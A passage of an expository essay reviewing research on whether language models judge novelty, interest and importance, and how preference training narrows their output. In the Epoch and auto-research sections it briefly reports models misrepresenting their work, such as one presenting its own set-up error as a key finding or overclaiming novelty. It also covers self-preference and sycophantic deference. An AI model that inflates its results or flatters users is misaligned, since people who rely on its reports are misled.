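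Opus 4.6 chose correctly in all 154 pairs, but perhaps not by judging novelty. On the human-written pairs, the same statement about reviewers raised its score only from 82.8% to 84.1%. If the statement had improved its judgement of novelty, its score on those pairs should have risen more. The statement may instead have prompted the model to look for whichever idea resembled a real conference paper. Style alone cannot explain the result, because the improvement remained after the researchers rewrote every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism. The model may have recognised the machine-written ideas by their content.

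The detailed criteria included a warning not to give credit for merely combining common methods. Deleting that warning and some related advice lowered all six models' scores on the machine-written pairs by 5 to 13 points, but made little difference on most human-written ones. Models seem to overrate plausible combinations of known methods. They also tend to produce ideas of this kind, which is a problem when a system has to filter its own proposals.

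Sternlicht and colleagues also gave the judges five related abstracts for each idea, since a literature search ought to help with recall. The results were mixed, and no judge gained more than 16 points. The researchers examined ten cases in which GPT-5.4 had been right without the abstracts and wrong with them. Sometimes it found each part of an idea in a different abstract and dismissed a combination that human reviewers had praised. In other cases it made the opposite mistake. Without the abstracts, it had correctly described one machine-written idea as "a broad composition of known components", but it judged the idea novel after finding that none of the five abstracts contained the whole idea. The prompt had told it to judge novelty relative to those abstracts, which probably encouraged the error.

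Better searching did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model that could search the literature without limit, scored 0.78 on a combined measure of accuracy for single ideas, where 1 is perfect. Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts scored 11 points higher at a tenth of the cost. Two specialised systems for checking novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt. If recall were the main difficulty, unlimited searching should have helped more. The judges' standard for how closely an idea can resemble earlier work and still count as novel seems to shift with the wording and with the text they were just given.

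### Whether models find the same things interesting as people

A literature search can't establish that something is interesting, so researchers usually compare a model's ratings with people's. They can also check whether the ratings stay the same when the instructions are reworded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on several judging tasks, each with five versions of the instructions. In one task, the models answered only yes or no to whether a reply in a conversation was interesting. Human annotators rated how well the versions matched in the task they asked for, and the average score was 76 out of 100, so the versions were close in meaning but perhaps not identical.

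The researchers measured agreement between the versions with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model calls 80% of replies interesting under each of two wordings, its verdicts will match by chance on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. If they match on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A model's verdicts can therefore be quite inconsistent even when their agreement rate seems high.

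For the question about interest, κ averaged 0.39 across the models, ranging from 0.15 for GPT-oss-120B to 0.55 for Kimi-K2.5. When the researchers ran one unchanged prompt five times with almost no randomness, κ was 0.89. The models' judgements of interest were much less stable than the judgements of people who followed different versions of the prompts, whose κ was 0.80 across a range of tasks.

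The models were less consistent when judging whether a reply was understandable than when judging interest, though. Judgements of understandability had an average κ of only 0.31, while judgements of whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence reached 0.69. Ordinary randomness had an effect of similar size, lowering κ to 0.39 at a typical setting with an unchanged prompt. Many of the verdicts were probably close calls that any small disturbance could reverse. This is a reason not to trust a single yes or no from these models, but it doesn't show that they are especially bad at judging interest.

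Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 people with some college mathematics to think about each mathematics problem for at least a minute, then rate its interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. The 18 problems were based mostly on American school competitions. Twelve language models rated the same problems 20 times each.

The models' average ratings agreed well with the human averages. R², the share of the variation in one set of ratings that a linear fit to the other explains, ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 across models. When the researchers split the people into two random halves, the halves agreed at 0.72, so the best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people did. However, there were only eighteen problems, and one of them, "What is 28 + 13?", was a deliberately dull control, and such an obvious case can raise a correlation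 by itself.

The models also seemed to treat interest and difficulty as nearly the same thing. R² between an individual person's ratings of the two averaged 0.47, while for the reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, it was 0.9 or higher. Difficulty is a reasonable clue to whether a competition problem is interesting, but people evidently look for other things too. A model that chose research problems by their difficulty could spend months on one that was hard but tedious.

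People also disagreed with one another more than most models disagreed with themselves. Mishra and colleagues measured how far a model's ratings of a problem would have to move, on average, to reproduce the spread of human ratings. Two halves of the human group differed by 9.5 points on the 100-point scale. Mistral 7B, a small model, came closest at 12.4 points, while GPT-5 was 21.2 points away and OpenAI's o3 was 21.9. Pooling o3's ratings with those of three Mistral models reduced the distance to 9.1. No single mathematician would match the human spread either, so a narrow range is hardly a defect in one judge, but it becomes a problem if thousands of students or researchers all rely on the same model to decide what is worth their time.

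Reasoning models showed one possible sign of interest that nobody had asked for. They wrote longer chains of reasoning about the school competition problems they later rated as interesting, and dismissed the others quickly. The pattern disappeared on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, perhaps because understanding those took most of the effort.

Agreement on human-written problems did not carry over to model-written ones. Mishra and colleagues had Mistral 7B, Qwen 235B Thinking and o3 write a total of 90 competition problems, removed the invalid ones by hand, and divided the set into five batches. Thirty people then rated how interesting they found problems from two of the batches, without knowing that models had written them. The average rating was 59 for Mistral's problems, 63 for Qwen's and 62 for o3's, with no significant difference, so models can write problems that people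 find fairly interesting once a person has checked that the problems make sense.

The models were much worse at predicting which of these problems people would like. The best, GPT-OSS-120B, had a correlation of 0.336 with the human ratings (an R² of about 0.11), which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A model's agreement with people on human-written problems also did not predict its agreement on machine-written ones. If anything, the relationship was negative (r = −0.45), though with so few models that could easily be chance.

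Some of the drop may come from the choice of problems. Every writer had been trying to be interesting, so the set probably contained nothing as dull as 28 + 13, and small differences are harder to predict. The content of the machine-written problems also differed systematically from that of the human-written ones. Whatever the cause, testing a judge on human work does not measure how accurately it will filter a model's output. Accuracy also dropped for novelty, with five of the six judges scoring lower on machine-written pairs under the detailed criteria.

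### Judging their own work

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above other work of equal quality. An early study, *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, measured it in GPT-4 and two weaker models using summaries of articles. Each model scored its own summaries and those from other sources on a scale of one to five. If GPT-4 gave 2.0 to a summary by Claude 2 and 3.0 to its own, the Claude summary received a normalised score of 2.0 / (2.0 + 3.0) = 0.4. A normalised score below 0.5 meant that the model rated its own summary higher.

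That number alone cannot distinguish bias from good judgement, because 0.4 was a fair score if GPT-4's summary really was better. A convincing test therefore needs someone else to decide which work is better. It should also word the question in more than one way, because the wording can change the result considerably. In one of the novelty experiments, Sternlicht and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare its own ideas with those of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet chose Opus's idea in 38.3% of pairs when it had detailed criteria, and in 66.9% when the prompt mentioned reviewers. Depending on the prompt, a researcher might have reported self-preference or something closer to modesty.

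The best recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and has been testing models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) described the first round, held in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and one attempt per task. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applied to people.

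*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard for employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

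This is stronger evidence of bias than the summary scores, since people had judged the rival work to be better. But those people worked for Epoch and may have favoured their colleagues' style. Self-preference would also help explain why the models relied on first attempts, since a model that rates its first draft above finished rival work would have little reason to revise it.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra was right to notice the missing answers, but it presented them as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have recognised a mistake in the set-up, fixed it and probably left it out of the findings.

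In the same round, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but it still put too much information in its chart, while Epoch's own designer made a simple one. Fable 5.1 could draw a chart that someone had specified, but it had trouble deciding what to leave out. It was good enough at basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and began to automate part of the work.

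Models can also overstate how new their work is. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, a comparison of research papers written by coding agents, found that Kimi Code presented its work as a novel method in 79% of its papers, often with an acronym-heavy name. The papers scored low on novelty because many of the ideas sounded like repackaged existing work. This is only indirect evidence of poor judgement, since an agent may be copying the style of published papers without judging novelty at all.

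### Choosing the next experiment

The strongest evidence for models' judgement comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The person or model being tested designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Otherwise, a model that programs quickly could look like one that chooses experiments well.

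Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best expert attempt on each task, so it needed about 43% as much for comparable progress. This is a demanding standard, because an average expert would have been easier to beat and the best attempts could come from different experts on different tasks. Models' efficiency on this test had also doubled about every three months since December 2025. A model that could not tell a promising experiment from a pointless one would waste most of its computing, so Opus 5.5 must have had a working sense of what was worth trying.

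That seems to conflict with Epoch's findings, especially since Mantell and Stewart listed designing informative experiments among the models' weaknesses. Differences in the models and the people may partly explain this. Epoch compared models with staff doing their usual jobs, to standards they had developed over years, whereas the experts in *TasteVal* were outsiders to the tasks. The kind of judgement was also different.

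When the goal is fixed, an experiment's value is the average goal-directed relevance of its possible results, however interesting or dull it seems. Suppose a researcher must choose between two ways of improving a program. Method A will gain 2 to 4 points, with an average of 3. Method B has a 40% chance of gaining 10 points and otherwise gains nothing, so its average is 4. Without an experiment, the researcher should choose B. A test that reveals whether B works would let the researcher use B if it does and A if it doesn't, for an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 points. The test therefore adds an average of 1.8 points, not counting the resources it uses. Measuring A more precisely would add nothing, because A can't gain more than the 4 points already expected from B.

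A model can estimate such values from the goal and what it has seen so far. If it draws the wrong conclusion from one experiment, the next will often go badly and give it a reason to reconsider. Someone deciding what matters in a finished piece of research has no such help. The answer depends on what readers already believe and what they might do with the result, neither of which is in the data. GPT-6 Astra might soon have caught its mistake about the missing answers if it had needed them for another round of experiments, but the mistake was in a report, and nothing corrected it until a person read the text.

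The sceptic's premise therefore fails where a model has a stated goal and gets results back. It is more plausible where a model must judge what is new or interesting without feedback, and even more so when the model is judging its own work. Most requests for insight come without such feedback, because nobody can say in advance what experiment would settle whether an observation is interesting.

Training may improve some of these judgements if researchers can find an outcome to train on. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing research ideas from published papers and recorded which idea had performed better in experiments. They trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs and combined it with a system for finding related papers. On new pairs published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended, the combined system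 predicted the better idea 77% of the time. Models without this training, including o3, did no better than guessing. On pairs about language processing, the combined system was right 64.4% of the time and human experts 48.9%.

The researchers' labels recorded which idea worked better, so the system learned to predict success rather than novelty or interest. A minor adjustment to a standard method may work reliably without being novel or interesting. The system was also less accurate on unpublished ideas, scoring 63.6% on a set that included some from an AI system. A model that chose its own research topics would be judging unpublished ideas like these.

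## How training for compliance bears on unprompted selection

Training on the results of experiments made GPT-4.1 better at predicting which research ideas would work. Most assistants are also trained on whether people like their answers. According to the sceptic's third premise, this teaches a model to treat only what bears on the prompt as relevant, so it stops picking out anything else. If a tuned model points out nothing unprompted, that does not confirm the premise, because the base model might not have done so either.

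### What the objective pays for

Developers usually start by training a base model to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into scores. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), and assumes that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

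P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

A separate reward model learns to predict r from the raters' choices. Developers then adjust the language model, written π, to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

The averages are taken over prompts x from a training collection, and the reward is also averaged over the model's answers y. π_ref is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), optimises the same objective without a separate reward model.

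Every reward in this formula is for an answer to a given prompt. The developers supply the prompts, so the model can increase its reward only by changing its answer, not by finding a better question. However, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that x can be the whole dialogue so far. In a long agent task, most of that text may come from the model's own earlier actions. If developers reward the model for the finished task, it can therefore increase its reward by choosing well what to look at next, although someone else still set the task.

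Nor does the objective penalise a remark for being unrequested. The best possible model under this formula is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose a user asks for spelling corrections in a contract that contains a ruinous clause, and the starting model warns about the clause in 20% of its answers. If the warning adds 0.3 to the reward and β is 0.1, the odds of a warning rise by a factor of e³ ≈ 20, and the trained model gives one in about 83% of answers. If raters find the warning a slight nuisance and it lowers the reward by 0.1, the model gives it in about 8%. If raters are indifferent, the figure stays at 20%.

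Whether the training suppresses warnings therefore depends on the raters and what they can see. A rater comparing two corrected contracts may not read closely enough to realise that the clause is ruinous, and will lose no money if the warning is missing. But a rater who sees one warning at a time isn't annoyed by receiving fifty false ones.

The objective can also turn a small majority among raters into near unanimity in the model's answers. If 52% of raters prefer the answer without the warning, the Bradley–Terry model puts the difference in reward at ln(52/48) ≈ 0.08. With β at 0.02, a model that starts out giving the warning half the time would end up giving it in about 2% of answers, although 48% of raters preferred it. If 52% had preferred the warning, the model would give it almost every time. A warning that matters only to some readers is vulnerable to this effect. *Diverse Preference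 Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the general result and gives the example of a rater with no strong preference between two synonyms, where the best RLHF model would still choose one of the words nearly all the time.

### Whether relevance shrinks to the request

A tuned model might recognise the ruinous clause but leave it out because its training rewarded doing so. More seriously, the training might damage its ability to recognise such clauses, and then asking it to look for them would not help much.

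Dierking and colleagues tested for both kinds of failure in a different setting. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. The training always favoured the same side. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the researchers had kept out of the training data.

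At the start of the experiment, the models could argue either side on request. As training went on, they became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the other side. The researchers then asked them to identify which answer expressed which side. On most of the questions where a model failed to follow the instruction, it also failed to identify the answers correctly. In a small share of cases, it recognised the right answer and still didn't give it.

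By analogy, a model that developers always rewarded for staying within the request might lose some of its ability to detect what lies outside it. The analogy is limited because the researchers deliberately made their training signal one-sided, whereas real post-training combines many aims and presumably rewards some warnings. The damage was also fairly easy to repair. Further training on the identification questions alone restored much of the models' ability to follow the instruction and left their default answers mostly unchanged. Some models that no longer picked the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words, at least until training had gone further.

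There is also evidence that post-training can create the ability to detect things. Macar and colleagues tested two versions of Gemma, and only the post-trained one could detect injected concepts. It reported far more of them when the researchers suppressed its refusals. In this case, post-training seems to have produced a useful detector but also made the model less likely to report what it detected.

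### Whether tuning narrows what a model produces

Tuning may also reduce the variety of possibilities a model considers, which would give it fewer chances to come across the one that matters. Studies of this question have measured two different things: how far a model's answers are from the training corpus, and how far they are from each other.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, measured distance from the corpus. They used an embedding φ, which turns a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The novelty of a text y is its distance from the nearest passage d in the training corpus C:

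novelty(y) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

For each text, they retrieved the 100 closest passages from the corpus and compared the text with them in pieces of 50 to 500 tokens. They then divided the similarity by the typical similarity for human writing from outside the corpus. A score of 1 means the text is about as close to the corpus as that human writing is, and a higher score means it is less novel. The models were SmolLM and SmolLM2, which are small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, but have fully public training data.

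Contrary to the sceptic's view, the instruction-tuned versions generally produced more novel text than the base versions on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and rewriting tasks. This held even though the researchers counted only answers that passed a test of correctness. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model said it was not harmful, and its answer scored 4.88. The tuned model's answer, which warned of a digestive blockage and advised people with certain health conditions to avoid swallowing gum, scored 0.51.

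This example is less reassuring than the score because the novelty of the advice the tuned model volunteered may have come from a mistake. According to the reference answer, gum passes through the digestive system. The correctness test also selected different questions for different models. The larger SmolLM2 base model solved 394 of the mathematics problems and its tuned version solved 649, so the tuned model's score included problems that the base model had not solved.

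Davydov and colleagues also compared text written with and without a prompt. With a prompt, the models continued a human document from its first 1,000 tokens. Without one, the base models started from an empty text, and the tuned models received a neutral instruction such as "Generate a text". Both kinds of model stayed closer to the corpus without a prompt. This may be partly because a continuation inherits any unusual subject from the human document. Still, removing the prompt did not lead the base models, which had no compliance training, to write anything unusual.

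A model that gave the same unusual answer every time would score well on this measure despite having no variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety directly in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and averaged the distance in meaning between pairs of answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

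| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Imitating examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Tuning reduced variety in these models, but the largest losses came before any preference training. The Think version had learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues link its steep drop in variety to that narrow source. RL-Zero kept most of its variety even though it also learned from rewards. But it solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think, and was much worse at following instructions.

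Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop remained on one programming test, about 60% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following instructions. In story writing, the number of effectively different stories per 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but a judging model still rated the tuned models' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, and the judge rated its stories higher only about half the time.

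Tuned models' answers also seem to vary less than people's. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, tested 20 leading models on requests that invite many different answers and found significantly less variety than among human writers. Larger models often varied less than smaller ones from the same family. The benchmark groups together a model's answers that are effectively the same and counts the groups, as *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. Ten jokes would count as four if seven were the same joke in different words and the other three all differed.

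### The dispute over the "hivemind"

The best-known claim is that different models have converged on the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured the similarity of two answers by comparing their embeddings. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help, two versions of Qwen wrote the same nine words.

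Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two sensible answers to one request will be far more alike than answers to unrelated requests. For example, a line comparing time to a river and a line comparing it to a thief share a subject, a length and a style. In their measurements, pairs of answers that expressed different ideas typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The excess over this baseline is real, but much smaller than it appeared in the comparison with unrelated requests.

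The original study also lacked human answers to the same requests. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, about 80% of the answers used a river. That may be a failure of imagination or an accurate reflection of human writing, where the comparison dates back to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few human answers to find out, but did not use them because they suspected that most had come from language models.

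Similarity between finished models does not identify its cause, and this is the larger gap in the evidence for the premise about compliance training. Jiang and colleagues called the causes unclear and suggested that the models may share training data, or that text from one may have ended up in another's training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety. Depending on the model and the data, fine-tuned models can also vary too much, and further fine-tuning can correct either problem.

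### Why ratings might favour the usual answer

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the narrowing to the raters. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so they may give typical answers higher marks than equally good unusual ones. The researchers wrote the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + noise

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias towards text that the base model finds likely. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same mark for correctness, but raters had also marked them for overall helpfulness. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so raters did find the more typical answer more helpful.

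Putting this reward into the training objective gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose three remarks are equally useful and the starting model makes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With γ at 5, the trained model would make them about 92%, 7% and 1% of the time. This would happen even if no rater disliked the rarer remarks.

Most answers stick to the question, so an observation that nobody asked for is usually unlikely text. The bias toward typical text would therefore lower its rating, and a warning would have to be useful enough to make up for that. This is the best reason to think that ordinary ratings discourage unprompted remarks. But answers rated equally correct can differ in clarity, and clear text may also be more typical, so some of α may be a fair reward for good writing.

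Some of the lost variety can be recovered. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers together with their probabilities. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. The gain may not come from the probabilities, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that simply asking for many answers worked about as well. After 50 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o had covered 90% of the possibilities when asked only for answers and 84% when also asked for probabilities.

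Karouzos and colleagues concluded, more pessimistically, that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone. However, they drew each answer separately, so the model could not see its earlier answers. A model writing a list can see them and avoid repeating them. Much of the variety seems to survive tuning, but the model shows it only when asked, and a sceptic can fairly say that this dependence is the problem.

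### Deference to the user's opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when this makes its answers less accurate. If a user writes that the payment terms in a contract are fine and only the spelling needs attention, a warning about the payment terms contradicts the user. A sycophantic model would rely on the user's opinion of what matters, and would be least likely to point out a problem where the user was most confidently wrong. If raters prefer agreement even slightly, the training objective can amplify that preference, just as it can amplify a slight preference for one synonym over another.

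A 2025 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, listed in Gwern's *'AI mode collapse' directory*, found, according to its title, that models trained for warmth and empathy become less reliable and more sycophantic. This is evidence that the tone developers reward can change how much a model defers to its users, but it doesn't cover all training to follow instructions. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, preference training made models less deferential, in that they kept giving the trained answer after the user explicitly asked for the other one.

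A sycophantic model may also detect an important problem but not report it, as when it detects that the payment terms are ruinous and praises them anyway. To distinguish this from a failure to detect the problem, a researcher could ask the same model about the same contract without the user's reassuring comment. If the model then warned about the terms, deference to the user had suppressed the warning.

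Deferring to one user can also conflict with what a reward model learns from many people. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 people's opinions on each answer in a large set. Reward models and language models acting as judges matched human ratings less well when individuals disagreed about an answer, even among answers of similar overall quality. People would also disagree about an observation that is vital to one reader and useless to another, and a reward model that predicts the average opinion will tend to undervalue it.

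### Why less variety does not have to mean less salience

None of these studies measured whether tuned models pick out fewer important things. A model asked 16 times to tidy up a payments log might point out a duplicate payment every time, which would be perfect selection with no variety. If it instead made 16 different remarks and never mentioned the duplicate, its answers would vary widely but leave the company's loss undetected.

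The sceptic's argument that less varied answers mean worse salience detection assumes that the important observations are among the rare answers that tuning removes. This is plausible for research ideas, since other people have probably already tried the obvious ones. It is much less plausible for the payments log, where any accountant would make the same remark.

Base models have the variety that tuned models lack, but their training gives them no goal for choosing what to mention. Given a contract with a ruinous clause, a base model might mention the clause if the contract looked like part of a lawyer's review, but add another harmless clause if it looked like a template, because the model only continues text. Removing the tuning would therefore restore variety without giving the model a way to choose what to mention.

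Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, show that variety has little value by itself. They used a standard creativity test in which a model lists ten words as different from one another as possible and is scored on their average distance in meaning. No family of models beat a program that drew nouns at random from a dictionary. They then required the words to relate to a cue as well. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words such as "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Novelty now counted only if the words were more relevant to the cue than chance would produce, so drawing nouns at random no longer worked.

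On this version, smaller and faster models generally produced more novel words, while larger, more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue. Nakajima and colleagues hypothesize that size, instruction tuning and safety training may move models along a trade-off between novelty and appropriateness, but their comparison cannot separate the three causes. If they are right, a tuned model loses some of its unusual associations, and the rest become more relevant. That could help someone waiting for a useful interruption, since most unusual associations are worthless. But "appropriate" in this test means close to a given cue, and an important observation is sometimes far from anything the user mentioned.

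Researchers have shown that tuning can greatly reduce the variety of a model's output and that some kinds of tuning increase deference. The claim that tuning destroys a model's sense of what matters is an inference. Olmo's training suggests that much of the loss of variety comes from imitating a few other models rather than from rewarding compliance.

### Using compliance to make models look further

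Training for compliance can even help with unprompted selection, because an operator can instruct a model to notice things. For example, the operator can write "tell the user about anything in the document that could cost them money" in the rules that precede every conversation. A model that follows instructions well should then mention a financially ruinous clause to a user who asked only about spelling. This is the middle grade of autonomy, watching under a standing instruction, but the user gets a warning they didn't ask for.

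Schaeffer and colleagues tested such wording on 12 topics and 15 models. One version asked the model to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. Another told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five rewordings raised most measures of variety. Under the strongest ones, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the researchers could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the wording mainly spread the answers more evenly over much the same ideas. As Schaeffer and colleagues note, providers can add such wording themselves, and users need not see it.

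An instruction of this sort has to be general enough to cover the unexpected and specific enough to rule out trivia. It also depends on the model's ability to carry it out, which is why Dierking and colleagues' result matters. If training had damaged a model's ability to recognise something, telling the model to look for it would achieve little until further training restored that ability.

### Changing what the training rewards

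Developers can also change the objective. Dierking and colleagues propose that developers specify how often each view should appear in answers to a contested question, then maximise reward while keeping the model close to those proportions. In their experiments, the method improved reward on one value while moving the spread of views on another closer to its target. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses special tokens to select which of several modes the model answers in, and trains the model for quality and variety together.

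*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward. If two answers earn the same reward but the model already gives one more often, training reinforces that one more often, so a small early lead can grow. The paper proposes scaling the reward by the inverse of the answer's probability. An answer that appears 10% of the time would then count nine times as much each time as one that appears 90% of the time, and the two would receive equal reinforcement overall. *PRISM* (2026) gives a practical reason to preserve variety. Once a model's attempts all resemble one another, further training only rewards variants of the same solution, and improvement stalls.

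All these methods widen the range of answers but do not determine which ones matter. They would help produce a warning about the clause only if the developers had counted such a warning among the answers worth keeping, or if the reward already gave it credit.

Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, trained models to find connections, which is closer to what Gwern wanted from daydreaming. They used a simplified version of the word game Codenames. One player sees a set of target words and a set of words to avoid, and must think of a single clue that points to several targets at once. Chair, altar and stage, for example, are all kinds of platform. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, guessed from the clue, and the training reward was

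reward = (targets guessed / all targets) − (wrong words guessed / all words to avoid) − (guesses not on the board / all guesses)

Suppose there were four targets and four words to avoid. If the guesser picked three targets and one word to avoid, the clue would earn 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. No human rater had to judge whether the clue was creative.

After this training, Qwen3 8B scored higher on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, most of them from tasks unlike the game. The gains were small. When the model listed unrelated words, for example, the average distance in meaning between them rose from 0.584 to 0.589. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 80% to 67%, a difference of only four problems out of 30. In the two smaller models, the same training improved most of the reasoning scores but reduced the range of words in those lists, by half in the smallest model. Deshpande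 and colleagues did not train a comparison model on another game, so the gains may not have come from the practice in association.

The game rewards a model for finding a link that nobody has named, but it also supplies the words to connect and scores the result immediately. Gwern's background process would also have to choose the facts and decide whether the connection was worth anyone's attention.

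Moving the reward to the end of a conversation would address the case of the ruinous clause more directly. Suppose a user who has just asked for spelling corrections rates the plain answer at 0.8 and the answer with a warning at 0.7, because the warning is a distraction. Training on those ratings favours leaving the warning out. If the user instead rates the whole conversation after discussing signing the contract and discovering the clause, the silent model might get 0.1 and the one that gave the warning 0.9, so training would favour giving the warning.

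The user would still have started the conversation, but the reward would depend on something the user had not thought to ask about. This works only if the consequences of an omission appear before the rating. A badly drafted clause may do no harm for three years, and a model that corrected the spelling without mentioning the problem would meanwhile receive the full reward.

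## Noticing what nobody asked about

The sceptic's fourth premise is that in ordinary use, when the user has a goal, models miss important things outside the request. People doing a narrow task miss such things too, sometimes spectacularly, so we can conclude little from a model's failures without some idea of how people perform.

### Gorillas in the data

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, invented a dataset that listed the body mass index and one day's step count of 1,786 people. They asked some students to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women took different numbers of steps on average, and to report anything else they could conclude. They asked the other students only what they concluded from the data. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a gorilla waving. The hypotheses could be tested without a plot, and students testing them often didn't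 draw one.

The odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high among the students without hypotheses. Yanai and Lercher described these students as almost five times more likely to find it, but an odds ratio exaggerates the difference. If half of the students with hypotheses had found the gorilla, a ratio of 4.8 would mean that 83% of the others did. The comparison also included only 33 students. *The data-hypothesis conversation*, a later reply to critics, says they called the design attentional misdirection. The description is fair, but a user's request can misdirect a model in the same way.

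*Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same data with only the open question, which had helped the students. Both models plotted steps against body mass index, then reported averages and correlations without mentioning anything strange. When GPT-4o was given the plot as an image and told to look again, it described the points as forming "an artistic pattern". When Claude was told to look closely, it first pointed out that the values stopped at suspicious limits. After receiving the image, it concluded that the data was probably artificial, but neither model mentioned a gorilla.

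Claude's conclusion was correct, and fake data would matter more to a scientist than what the picture showed. But Claude reached that conclusion only after two hints. In *Are LLMs able to notice the “gorilla in the data”?*, an online discussion of the test, one reader reported that GPT-4o saw the gorilla easily when given just the plot and asked what it saw. The reader suspected that the earlier messages about summary statistics had kept the model focused on the statistics. Naming the animal didn't always help. In *OpenAI vs the gorilla dataset*, a user asked OpenAI's data analysis tool about the gorilla in the chart, and it took the word figuratively.

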